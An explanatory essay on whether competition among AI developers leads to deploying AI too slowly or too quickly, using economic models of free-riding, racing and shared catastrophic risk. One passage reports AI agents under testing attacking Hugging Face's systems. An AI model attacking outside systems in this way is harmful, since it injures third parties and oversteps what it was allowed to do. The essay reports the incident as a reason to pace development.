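# Whether competition makes AI deployment too cautious once forgone benefits are counted

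## What it means to deploy AI too cautiously

Each time a company finishes an artificial intelligence (AI) system, it must decide when and how widely to release it. Economists, AI researchers and company executives disagree about whether competition leads developers to release systems too slowly or too quickly. During a delay, people go without the system's benefits, such as tumours found earlier, experiments finished sooner and office hours saved. These forgone benefits are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients whom an unreleased system would have helped. A rushed release, however, may injure people or help criminals, and some researchers think the most advanced systems could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

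Deployment means putting an AI system into use outside the team that developed it, whether by the public, a business customer or other staff of the same company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, calls a company's own use of its system internal deployment.

### The efficiency benchmark

Deployment is too cautious, as the term is used here, if it is slower than the efficiency benchmark, and too hasty if it is faster. The benchmark is the pace that would maximise total expected benefit minus harm for everyone affected, including the developer's shareholders and customers, rival companies, bystanders and people who never use the system. Because it measures only the total and not how gains and losses are distributed, an efficient pace can still leave some people worse off.

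An expected value is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool for reading hospital scans would do $10 million of good a year, but has a 10 percent chance of a hidden fault that would do $50 million of damage a year. The expected damage is $5 million a year, so the tool's expected value is $5 million a year, and each month of delay costs society about $400,000. If the chance of a fault were 25 percent, the expected damage would be $12.5 million a year, and using the tool would do more harm than good on average. The economist Joshua Gans puts the same test in symbols in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). Within a single period, adoption is worthwhile when *b* > *µd*, where *b* is the benefit, *d* the damage and *µ* the probability that the damage is real.

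Timing matters because of discounting, which counts a gain or a loss for less the later it comes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) uses a discount rate of 3 percent a year in a model of competing AI developers. At that rate, a gain that arrives a month late loses about a quarter of one percent of its value.

A developer can be slow by one standard and fast by another. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) gives an example, in which a firm chooses how widely to use AI that exposes it to security breaches. Because it fears a breach, the firm uses less AI than it would if breaches were impossible. But a breach also hurts others, such as customers whose records leak. If the firm loses *L*, society loses (1 + *e*)*L*, where *eL* is the damage to others, which the firm has no reason to count. So even with this caution, it may deploy more AI than is good for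 society.

A company without rivals would have no race to win, but it would still collect only part of the good its product does and bear only part of the harm, so its pace is not the right benchmark either. Showing that competition slows developers therefore doesn't show that they are too slow, since competition might slow a company that was going too fast and bring it closer to the efficient pace. The current release schedule is also a poor benchmark because it may itself be too fast or too slow.

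Economic models require the same care. Gan compares three racing developers with a common rule that sets one pace for all three to maximise their joint payoff. Gan points out that this pace differs from the social optimum, because the joint payoff leaves out consumers' gains and the losses of people outside the companies. Counting those gains could justify a faster pace, and counting those losses could justify a slower one. If developers move faster than the common rule, that is evidence of haste, but it does not measure how far they are from the social optimum.

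### Why private incentives miss the benchmark

An externality is a cost or benefit that a decision brings to others and that the decision-maker has no reason to count. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of AI-made disinformation on social media, which may be profitable for the platforms and disastrous for democracy. Firms in their model bear only part of the damage from a disaster, so they can adopt the technology faster than is efficient. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, likewise find that an unregulated market is unlikely to limit the risks of AI as much as society would want. When the externality is a benefit, however, the decision-maker tends to do too little.

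Three gaps between private and social value give a developer reason to delay:

- Uncaptured benefits: a developer receives as profit only a fraction of the good its product does (its capture share), much as a beekeeper sells the honey while the neighbours' orchards get their pollination free.
- Information spillovers: rivals learn from a deployment without paying for it, as every restaurant owner in a town learns from the first one to open on an untried street.
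- Liability: a developer that must pay for a large fraction of the harm (its liability share) and collects little of the good will hold back, as a town takes the diving board out of its pool because it pays for the injuries and earns nothing from the fun.

Two others give it reason to hurry:

- The prize: arriving before rivals brings a private gain that comes partly out of their pockets, as when a newspaper prints a story an hour early and takes the other paper's readers, who are hardly better informed for it.
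- The shared hazard: one developer's action can create a risk of catastrophe that falls on everyone, as a household that burns its rubbish in a dry summer saves itself a trip and puts the whole village at risk.

All five can affect the same company in the same week, so listing them does not show their net effect. When spillovers are large, developers may free-ride by holding back to learn from trials whose cost and risk others bear. A large prize encourages them to deploy sooner, and can lead them to disregard even a danger they share. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts a planner, who would deploy only when the expected total gain exceeds the loss from ruin, with competitors, for whom that loss cancels out of the decision because each would suffer it whether it came first or second.

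Liability can leave a developer too cautious or not cautious enough, depending on how much of the harm it pays for. A developer that pays for almost none of the harm it causes has a reason to hurry. The share of the harm it pays for therefore has to be compared with the share of the benefits it captures, for each product separately, and the same company may be too slow with one product and too fast with another.

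### Deployment and development

Development means training a stronger model. It comes before deployment, often by months, and has its own dangers. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. No customer had been using the agents, so a rule that governed only releases would have applied too late to prevent the attack.

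Gan's model separates the two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it adds up with each gain in capability. Halting development eliminates step hazard, while state hazard continues, though it falls as safety research accumulates. Serving customers and training new models use the same chips, so a developer that slows its research has more computing power for customers who want to use existing models. Slower development and wider deployment can therefore go together, even if income from customers also helps to pay for the next round of training.

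Companies have begun to treat development and deployment as separate decisions. OpenAI introduced a compulsory test of alignment (whether a system behaves as its makers intend) before staff could use its Astra model more widely, and it has said it will slow or stop either development or deployment where it cannot make a system safe enough. The difference also matters to rivals, who see a release but not the work behind it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can race or hold back, and finds that mutual restraint is easier to sustain when each firm commits to revealing its internal progress before deployment.

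### Reversible and irreversible steps

How much caution is efficient depends heavily on whether anyone can undo a mistake. Suppose the scan-reading tool has a 25 percent chance of having the fault, and only a year of use would reveal whether it does. The first year then brings an expected loss of $2.5 million. If the hospital can withdraw a faulty tool, the second year brings a 75 percent chance of gaining $10 million and otherwise nothing, which is an expected gain of $7.5 million. The expected total over two years is a gain of $5 million. If the hospital has let its radiologists go and cannot do without the tool, the second year brings the same expected loss as the first, and the expected total is a loss of $5 million. Under these assumptions, the option to withdraw raises the break-even chance of harm from 20 percent to about 33 percent. The assumptions follow Gans, except that they leave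 out discounting and partial adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman treat reversibility as a matter of degree. In their model, a sector of the economy should switch to a new technology once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. The expected loss is the chance that a disaster strikes at that moment, multiplied by the chance that the sector cannot then return to the old technology and by the value of what it would lose by being stuck. The reason for waiting therefore disappears as the chance of being stuck approaches zero. In the model, a sector that can go back does so as soon as disaster strikes, whereas in practice some damage occurs before anyone notices. They give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to roll back even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

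How a developer releases a model matters as much as the model itself. A developer can switch off a model it offers through its own website, but, as Bengio and colleagues note, it cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers set in training that make the model work) once it has published them. Even offering a model through a website gives the developer only partial control, because others can train a cheaper model to imitate the stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation.

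Delay can also do irreversible harm. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks it unlikely that a society that stopped AI development would take an extremely long time to restart it, since people would hardly forget about something so useful. That may well be right, but a restart would come too late for anyone who died during the pause of a disease that AI could have helped cure. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) his father's death from a disease for which a cure came only a few years later.

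### Three answers and what divides them

One view is that developers deploy AI too slowly because they capture little of the benefit, rivals learn from their work for free, and they bear losses when things go wrong. Gans says that economists who study innovation usually worry about slowness, and that calls to pause AI depart from this. The opposite view is that developers deploy too fast because whoever is first keeps the reward while everyone shares the risk. A third view is that they deploy some products too slowly and others too fast.

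Much of the public argument for slowing down AI concerns its development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible and expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because the benefits are so great, but wants legislation to limit the speed of development. Neither position implies that hospitals should wait longer to use existing models. In the earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks for the government to have the power to block the most advanced models when tests show unacceptable risks, but fears that regulators will delay what AI later makes possible, above all in medicine. That delay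 would come from the approval system rather than from competition, and the two causes need different remedies.

The three answers differ on several questions of fact. Do developers wait to see how a rival's release turns out, or does the fear of falling behind outweigh what they could learn by waiting? Does the threat of lawsuits and lengthy approval keep useful products off the market, or mostly harmful ones? How much good is lost in a month of delay, and who loses it? Do harms come to light only when people use a system, or would testing and time reveal them anyway? This last uncertainty creates what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed.

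People disagree most about tail risk, a small or disputed probability of a very large and possibly irreversible loss. Grace considers the harm from stopping AI too much to be minuscule compared with the harm from stopping it too little. That comparison depends on whether delay lowers the danger, and Amodei's view on this has changed with the technology. He thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time, but that another year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero, or who expects developers to waste the extra time, need only weigh the forgone benefits against the ordinary harms.

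## The case that developers wait for rivals to go first

The argument that competition slows deployment rests mainly on information spillovers, which let developers free-ride by learning from a rival's launch without bearing its losses. Take an AI agent that prepares and files people's tax returns. Before anyone sells one, no developer knows whether it will get enough returns right, whether customers will trust it, or how the tax office will treat its mistakes. The first developer to launch finds out, but it spends engineers' time, gives refunds and perhaps damages its reputation. Its rivals can watch, avoid those losses if the launch fails, and sell a copy within months if it succeeds. So each developer would rather launch second, and if they all wait, the agent arrives late or never.

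In the strongest form of the argument, deployment is too slow even though no developer is timid and each weighs its own costs and gains correctly. Firms would have a reason to free-ride even without liability and official approval, but people who hold this view add that both make going first more expensive. The first applicant for approval, for example, may have to work out with the regulator what counts as proof, while later applicants can look it up.

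Economists study this kind of waiting with the two-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between two slot machines, at least one of which has unknown odds. Each pull earns something and reveals something about the machine, so the gambler has to decide how long to keep giving up likely winnings to learn more. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extends the problem to several players who watch one another's results. Information then becomes a public good, and each player is tempted to free-ride on the others' trials. But Bolton and Harris also found an encouragement effect, in which players have a reason to try more now because a good result will lead others to run trials that they can learn from too. How far this offsets free-riding depends on the kind of news that a trial brings.

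### A trial worth making that nobody makes

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) models the simplest kind of news, a single success that proves the risky option is good. In the model, *N* firms continuously choose how to divide their resources between a safe option and a risky one. In the tax example, the safe option is the ordinary software that a developer already sells, which earns *s* a year. The risky option is the agent, which is either good for every firm or bad for every firm. A bad agent earns nothing. A good one produces payoffs at random times, with an average of λ payoffs a year for a firm that commits fully to it. Together these payoffs average *g* a year, which is more than *s*.

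Firms see one another's choices and results. Since a bad agent never succeeds, one success at any firm proves that the agent is good, and every firm then adopts it permanently. Until then, each month of trying without success lowers *p*, the chance that the agent is good. Keller and colleagues have in mind health authorities trying a new drug, or oil companies exploring an untouched site.

A firm that cared only about this year's income would drop the agent once *pg* fell below *s*. It pays to go on for longer, because a success would bring in money for ever. To see how much longer, consider a firm making the last trial before everyone gives up. Over a year, it forgoes *s* and expects to earn *pg*, so the trial costs it *s* − *pg*. It expects successes at a rate of *p*λ a year. A success raises each firm's income from *s* to *g* from then on, and with a discount rate of *r* a permanent gain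 of *g* − *s* is worth (*g* − *s*)/*r* today. If no success comes, the firms fall back on the safe option, which is worth what it was before, so they lose nothing further. Write *m* for *r*/λ, the discount rate divided by the arrival rate of successes. The trial is then worth *p*(*g* − *s*)/*m* to each firm, and *N* firms that add up their gains should stop when

*Np*(*g* − *s*)/*m* = *s* − *pg*

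Solving for *p* gives the cutoff:

*p* = *ms* / ((*m* + *N*)(*g* − *s*) + *ms*)

Keller and colleagues prove that this is the best rule for cooperating firms. They derive it by requiring that, at the cutoff, the value of the whole programme of trials equals *s* and has zero slope.

Let *s* = 1, *g* = 2 and *m* = 1. A lone firm stops trying the agent when the chance has fallen to 1/3, while five cooperating firms stop only at 1/7. Suppose the chance is now 1/4. A firm that tries the agent gives up 0.5 a year. The information is worth 0.25 to that firm and 1.25 to the five together, so at least one firm should try it.

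Five rivals acting independently won't do this. Keller and colleagues look for Markov equilibria, in which each firm's choice depends only on the current value of *p* and no firm could do better by changing its plan. In the only such equilibrium where all the firms behave alike, they stop at 1/3, as a lone firm would. There is no encouragement effect, because a firm that has a success already knows everything it needs to know, so later trials by others are worth nothing to it.

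The firms also slow down long before they stop. With these figures, five rivals begin to hold back when the chance drops below about 48 percent. At 40 percent, their combined effort is roughly a sixth of what a single firm without rivals would put in. In that range, competition slows trials that cooperating firms would pursue at full effort.

Firms that stop early abandon some good products. If the agent starts with an even chance of being good and is in fact good, rivals give up before the first success half the time, while cooperating firms would do so one time in six. A monopolist would also abandon half the good products, so the loss at this stage comes from each firm ignoring the gains to the others, not from any extra caution that rivalry creates.

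Firms can do somewhat better by taking turns, with one trying the agent while the others wait. If they switch a limited number of times, however, one firm must go last, and it has no reason to continue below 1/3. Keller and colleagues found equilibria that get arbitrarily close to 1/7, in which the turns keep getting shorter and no firm is ever last. But near the end, only one firm at a time tries the agent when five should. These equilibria also disappear if firms can change course only at fixed intervals, however short, so they are unlikely to help companies that make decisions at weekly meetings.

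The size of the problem depends on *m*, and setting *m* = 1 favors the argument. At Gan's discount rate of 3 percent a year, that value implies an average wait of 33 years for a good product's first success. If the wait is one year, *m* is 0.03, and rivals that start from even odds abandon about 3 percent of good products instead of half. They are still slow, because at a chance of 40 percent the five rivals use about two-fifths of their capacity, and at 20 percent they together do about a quarter of what one firm could. A company whose product will be out of date in eighteen months discounts the future much more steeply than 3 percent a year, so the realistic value of *m* is probably between 0.03 and 1.

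### When the news is a failure

Developers also worry about an agent that works well for months and then sends a thousand people's bank details to the wrong address. Here the informative event is a failure, and everyone grows more confident the longer a product runs without one. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) analyses this case, using the example of lithium-ion batteries, which are lighter than nickel–cadmium ones. After lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires in several incidents on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350.

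In the simplest version, a good product never fails, while a bad one fails at an average rate of λ a year, and each failure costs its user *h*. The safe alternative costs *s* a year. One failure anywhere proves the product bad, and everyone returns to the safe option. Let *q* be the chance that the product is bad. If *N* cooperating firms all adopt it until the first failure, a good product costs them nothing. A bad one costs nothing until it fails. One firm then pays *h*, and all of them pay *s* a year from then on. Discounting these costs back from the unknown date of the failure, Keller and Rady find that adoption is worthwhile as long as *q* is below

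(*r* + *N*λ)*s* / ((*rh* + *Ns*)λ)

If *s* = 1, λ*h* = 2 and *r* = λ, a bad product costs twice as much to run as the safe one. A lone firm will start if the product has at least a 1/3 chance of being good, while five cooperating firms need only a 1/7 chance. These cutoffs are the same as in the example with successes, but five rivals no longer behave like a lone firm. In the symmetric Markov equilibrium, they start when the chance is about 26 percent and adopt the product fully when it is about 45 percent or higher, as cooperating firms would.

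| | Successes are the news: chance of a good product at which trials stop | Failures are the news: chance of a good product at which trials can start |
|---|---|---|
| One firm without rivals | 33% | 33% |
| Five rivals | 33% | about 26% |
| Five firms cooperating | 14% | 14% |

A firm with rivals starts earlier than it would alone. If it runs the product for a while without a failure, the others become more willing to adopt it. That period doesn't prove the product safe, so the first firm can still learn from their use. This is called the encouragement effect. Keller and Rady show that when news comes in the form of failures, the effect appears in the symmetric Markov equilibrium and in every Markov equilibrium in which firms take turns at the start.

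Firms are too reluctant to go first, because the pioneer pays the whole extra cost of an early trial but counts only its own benefit from what the trial reveals. Between 14 and 26 percent, a trial is worth making overall, but no firm makes it. The firms won't change their minds either, because a product nobody is using produces no new evidence.

Waiting also benefits a firm less than before. Keller and Rady describe an unequal equilibrium between two firms in which one tries the product while its prospects are worst and the other takes over later. During that first stage, the firm that waits expects no gain from the product, because it will have to run the trial itself afterwards, while the firm that goes first does expect a gain.

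Developers learn whether customers want a product mainly from its successes, and whether it is dangerous mainly from its failures. So this model suggests that when developers hesitate because they fear harm, having rivals makes them less hesitant, though still more hesitant than would be best for the group. Developers can therefore be too slow even when competition isn't the cause, and breaking them up or merging them would have quite different effects depending on whether it is.

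### Whether firms can escape the trap

The pessimistic results assume that firms respond only to the current odds, but real companies also remember what their rivals did. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) shows that free-riding can disappear completely when firms can respond to that history. In the efficient equilibrium, all firms keep trying, and if one stops in order to free-ride, the rest stop too. This threat is credible at the odds where it matters because no firm would want to continue alone at those odds. A firm that stopped would therefore end everyone's trials, not just its own, so it faces the same choice as someone deciding for the whole group.

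The threat of punishing shirkers can sustain efficient experimentation if news arrives continuously and with some noise, like daily sales figures. In a five-firm example from Hörner and colleagues, a firm on its own would stop experimenting when the chance that the product is good falls to 45 percent. Firms in the symmetric Markov equilibrium stop at 40 percent, and those in the best equilibrium continue to the efficient 27 percent. But if a single success proves the product is good, the threat is not credible, because no firm would refuse to sell a product known to be good just to punish a shirker. The cutoff then stays where a lone firm would put it. If news comes as failures instead, Hörner and colleagues conjecture that efficiency is possible but don't prove it.

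AI companies receive a steady stream of usage figures and complaints, which is closer to the favourable case. But an efficient equilibrium is only one of many, and the firms would all have to expect it. The proofs also concern firms that can revise their decisions at very short intervals. Hörner and colleagues report that players in one laboratory version of the game took turns instead of following the efficient plan. I would not use these equilibria to predict that free-riding goes away, but they do show that rivals who can learn from each other need not free-ride.

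Developers must also be able to see their rivals' results. Outsiders can tell that a company has kept its agent on sale, but they rarely see its profits or error logs. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) studies two players who see each other's choices but not each other's results. A player whose rival keeps trying can't tell whether the rival has succeeded or is merely persisting, and so stays more hopeful than if the rival's failures were public. Each player also has a reason to persist in order to look successful, because a rival that suspects a success will try more itself.

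In the two-player model, the players run too few trials when results are public. When results are private, they run at least as many as they would with public results. In equilibria where neither player chooses at random, the number of trials they run before giving up on a bad product is between one and two times the efficient number. Keeping results private can therefore lead players who would have been too cautious to be not cautious enough.

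*Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) reaches the milder conclusion that spillovers can substantially reduce free-riding. In its model, exploring adds to a common stock of knowledge, and firms earn private returns by exploiting that stock. Spillovers make the stock grow faster, which gives each firm more reason to explore.

### What the models leave out

In the bandit games, a firm gains nothing by being first, a bad product hurts only its users, and after the worst failure everyone goes back to the safe option. Changing any of these assumptions moves the cutoffs.

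#### A prize for being first

In the earlier example with successes, a lone firm stops at 1/3 and five cooperating firms stop at 1/7. If the firm that has the first success also earns an extra *x* a year at its rivals' expense, its cutoff becomes 1/(3 + *x*). When *x* = 4, the firm stops at the efficient cutoff of 1/7. The four rivals would have gained 1 each from the success, so a prize of 4 gives the pioneer the full value of what they would have learned for free, and it no longer has a reason to hold back.

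A larger prize leads to too many trials. If the winner also takes half of what each rival earned from its old product, *x* is 6, and a firm will keep trying until the chance falls to 1/9. The extra income is taken from rivals, so it doesn't justify the extra trials. Free-riding is therefore a reason for some prize, but the argument that firms are too cautious holds only while the prize is smaller than the value of what rivals would learn for free.

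Firms in the same market may rush to enter at first and then prefer to wait. Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee (2022), in *Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant*, model two firms that privately investigate a new market and see only whether the other has entered. Early on, an entry reveals little because the entrant can't yet know much, and each firm is mainly tempted to enter first. Later, an entry is strong evidence that the market is good and the rival follows at once, so each firm would rather wait. Compared with the timing that would maximise their joint profit, firms enter too soon in the early phase, and if neither has entered by then, they tend to enter too late. The researchers add that customers' reluctance to switch suppliers can improve the outcome, since it lets the first entrant keep more of its reward.

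#### Harm to outsiders

Suppose a bad agent also does damage of *e* a year to people outside the five firms for as long as a firm uses it, through errors that nobody notices at the time. The efficient cutoff for five firms then rises from 1/7 to (1 + *e*)/(7 + *e*). At *e* = 2 it is 1/3, the same cutoff that rivals choose on their own if they pay for none of the damage. At *e* = 5 it is 1/2, so those rivals, who still stop at 1/3, carry on much too long. Damage to others can therefore cancel or reverse the effect of free-riding.

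Benefits to others instead lower the efficient cutoff. If *e* is 2 but a good agent is worth 3 a year to society and only 2 to its developer, the efficient cutoff falls back to 1/5. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would set its cutoff at 3/5. Liability matters most in this version of the argument.

#### A failure that ends the game

In *Breakdowns*, a failure is costly but also useful, because everyone learns from it to stop. After a catastrophe, nobody would be able to use that lesson. The model can include a shared hazard if each failure costs its user *h*, as before, and also costs each of the five firms *L*, whether or not it was using the product. When *L* is less than half of *h*, a firm on its own is still too cautious. At half of *h*, its cutoff is efficient. When *L* is twice *h*, the firm will start using the product at a 71 percent chance that it is good, although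 the five together should require 78 percent. When *L* is very large, the firm accepts a chance of a bad product about two-thirds higher than it should, even before counting losses to people outside the industry.

A shared hazard also weakens the motive to wait, since letting a rival go first is no protection against it.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms advancing a technology. Each earns more as it moves ahead and less as its rival does, and every advance risks a disaster that ends all income for both. Even when each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the leading firm always goes at least as far as a monopolist would. A rival's progress never weakens the incentive to take the next step, and usually strengthens it. But in this model the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so the result bears more on the pace of development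 than on deployment.

Fear of disaster can still make rivals hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, whose model most closely resembles the bandit games, compares racing at full speed with pacing, in which the leader stops to let safety research catch up. Only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, both are when it is moderate, and only pacing is when it is high. But safety in this model improves at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, so they are waiting for better protection rather than for a rival to make the first mistake. They also count only their own lost profits, so they can hold back much less than the rest of society would want.

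## The case that competition makes developers hurry

Suppose a developer has trained a model that could win it most of the market, and its safety team asks for one more month of testing. The month would make a catastrophe slightly less likely for everyone, including rivals and people who have never heard of the company. But the developer alone risks losing the market by waiting, because a rival may release its model first. So the developer may refuse the extra testing even if it knows exactly how dangerous its model is.

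Free-riding gives developers a reason to wait, and that argument differs from the case for hurrying mainly over what a developer loses by coming second. A developer benefits from waiting if it can easily learn from the pioneer's mistakes, and from hurrying if coming second means losing the customers for good.

### What a month's delay costs a racing developer

Gan quantifies this with a model of three developers in a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for training stronger models. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge accumulates, and a year's worth cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A catastrophe at any one developer wipes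 out all three.

If the three developers survive, each keeps its business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership, worth as much as the three businesses together. Developers that arrive at the same time are equally likely to win it. A year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

One more month of delay reduces what a developer expects to earn by 0.25 percent because income arrives later, and by another 2.5 percent because its chance of the prize falls, so the month has to add at least 2.75 percent of extra safety. Gan defines the value of a month as the reduction in risk when all three developers delay one more month together. A developer that delays alone gets only a third of that reduction, because the other two thirds of the danger come from its rivals. It therefore accepts the delay only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75 percent,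 or about 8.3 percent. A common rule that delayed all three would leave their chances of the prize unchanged, so extending it by a month would be worthwhile if the value of a month were at least 0.25 percent.

With *N* developers, a monthly discount rate *r*, a prize that makes up a fraction *π* of the industry's value, and a number *κ* for how strongly a head start improves the odds, a racing developer slows down only if the value of a month is at least

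*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

while the common rule requires only *r*. The difference in pace is very large:

| | Computing power spent on stronger models | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
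| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule nearly halts research, and the period ends after 69 months only because total computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and did not measure how fast developers are moving. Gan then assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and chose *κ* to produce that share. The advantage of a year's head start comes from this fitting, and nobody has observed it among AI customers. The calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be if developers really are racing that fast.

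It is also uncertain how much of the haste is due to the prize. Removing the reward for speed first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each developer must first count all the danger from its own research, removing the reward accounts for only 39 percent. The average of the two is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. If that chance is below about 12 percent, the fitted model no longer works, because developers would use more than half their computing power for research even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, though those figures do not assume a takeoff this fast.

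This argument also depends on the extra months making AI safer. If safety knowledge did not grow, a delay would only prolong the danger, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following the common rule.

The common rule also ignores everyone outside the three companies, including the patients and customers who would have to wait for better AI, and this is the more serious limitation for the question of forgone benefits. If the rule included these people, the racing pace would be efficient only if each month of delay destroyed about 8.3 percent of everything at stake, or nearly two-thirds of it in a year. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the required loss falls to 1.7 percent a month, or about 18 percent a year. Both losses are steep, but the second is much easier to defend.

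In Gan's model, if every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace of the common rule. Information spillovers therefore slow developers in this model too, but here the slowdown brings them closer to their joint optimum. In practice, developers keep much of their research private and publish the rest late, so they still have reason to race. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model omits.

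### How far two rivals will go

In Gan's model, developers choose a pace once and cannot react to one another. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let each of two firms decide at every moment whether to stop advancing its technology for good, and let it respond when the other stops. A firm whose rival has stopped keeps advancing as long as the growth rate of its profits from doing so exceeds the hazard, which is the rate at which disaster would strike.

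In one of their illustrations, if the unit of time is a year, a firm's progress raises the value of its technology by 30 percent a year. When the two firms are level, moving ahead alone would also take customers from the other, which adds 50 percent a year. So each is willing to continue until the hazard reaches 80 percent a year. But since both advance, neither takes any customers, and their profits grow by only 30 percent a year. Two cooperating firms would stop when the hazard reached 30 percent a year.

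In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this case, both firms continue to 80 percent, about two and a half years longer than cooperating firms would. The hazard grows as the technology advances, and the calculated chance of disaster during that extra time is 71 percent.

The finding that the leading firm goes at least as far as a monopolist depends on the assumption that a stronger rival never reduces the percentage gain from moving ahead. This assumption fits two companies competing for the same customers better than it fits a market where a company gives up once it falls far behind.

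#### Slow news and low trust

All this assumes that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If there is a delay, the firm that stops first loses business to a rival that is still advancing, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium in which disaster is certain.

How slowly news must arrive to sustain endless racing depends on the figures. In a second illustration, the hazard is constant at 100 percent a year, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers them by 25 percent. Endless racing is an equilibrium only if firms take more than 15 years on average to learn about each other. AI companies surely learn faster than that. But if the hazard were below 50 percent a year, the firms would race however well they could observe each other, so better monitoring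 helps only when the danger is already extreme.

Even with faster news, each firm would rather stop second, so both may continue for a while as each waits for the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that when monitoring is fast enough, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay in the news.

Lack of trust is harder to overcome. Each firm may fear that the other would never stop, whatever the danger. In the same illustration, with news that takes two years on average, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium if each sees less than about a 9 percent chance that the other is rational. A firm is willing to stop first only if it puts that chance at 17 percent or more. Better monitoring can make things worse. At a chance of about 8 percent, the firms can agree to stop together when news takes more than 28 months. When it takes between about seven and 28 months,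 they cannot agree, because each prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Stopping becomes possible again when news takes less than about seven months.

The firms in this model know the hazard at every level of technology in advance, so a firm that waits learns nothing from its rival's experience. The model therefore excludes the main reason for free-riding, while models of free-riding mostly leave out the prize and the shared hazard. Both sets of results can be correct, but they don't show whether the pressure to hurry or the incentive to wait is stronger in a real AI company.

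### How a catastrophe can drop out of the decision

One might expect a large enough disaster to frighten everyone into waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* disputes this with a simple piece of algebra. Let *V* be the value of a very advanced AI system, *I* the cost of deploying it, *π* the chance that it is safe, and *D* the loss that each of two rivals suffers if it is not. If the winner takes everything, the first to deploy expects

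*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

and the other expects −(1 − *π*)*D*. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Going first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* may be.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the system is worth $50 billion, costs $9 billion to deploy and has a 90 percent chance of being safe. A catastrophe would cost each rival $1 trillion. The first to deploy expects to lose $64 billion, and its rival expects to lose $100 billion. Each is therefore $36 billion better off going first than second, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed. If the catastrophe cost each rival $10 trillion instead, the expected losses would be $964 billion and $1,000 billion, and going first would still be better by $36 billion.

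Developers deploy at an expected loss within a range of values that the paper calls the "suicide region". This region widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because the value needed to justify deployment rises while the value at which developers deploy stays the same.

The weak point is the comparison between going first and coming second, which depends on the assumption that if one developer waits, the other will deploy the same risky system anyway. Suppose instead that there is only a 90 percent chance the rival deploys, and that otherwise nobody deploys and nobody loses anything. With the $10 trillion catastrophe, waiting now has an expected cost of $900 billion, against $964 billion for going first, so the developer waits. With the $1 trillion catastrophe, waiting costs $90 billion against $64 billion, so it still deploys. The size of the disaster therefore matters again if restraint might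 prevent it. In the paper's set-up, more time for safety research also raises *π*, so two developers that both waited would face a smaller danger later.

The paper cites work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that mutual restraint can be stable before a race begins if the harm from a catastrophe would exceed the advantage of being first. The paper applies its own result to races already under way, where each side expects the other to continue.

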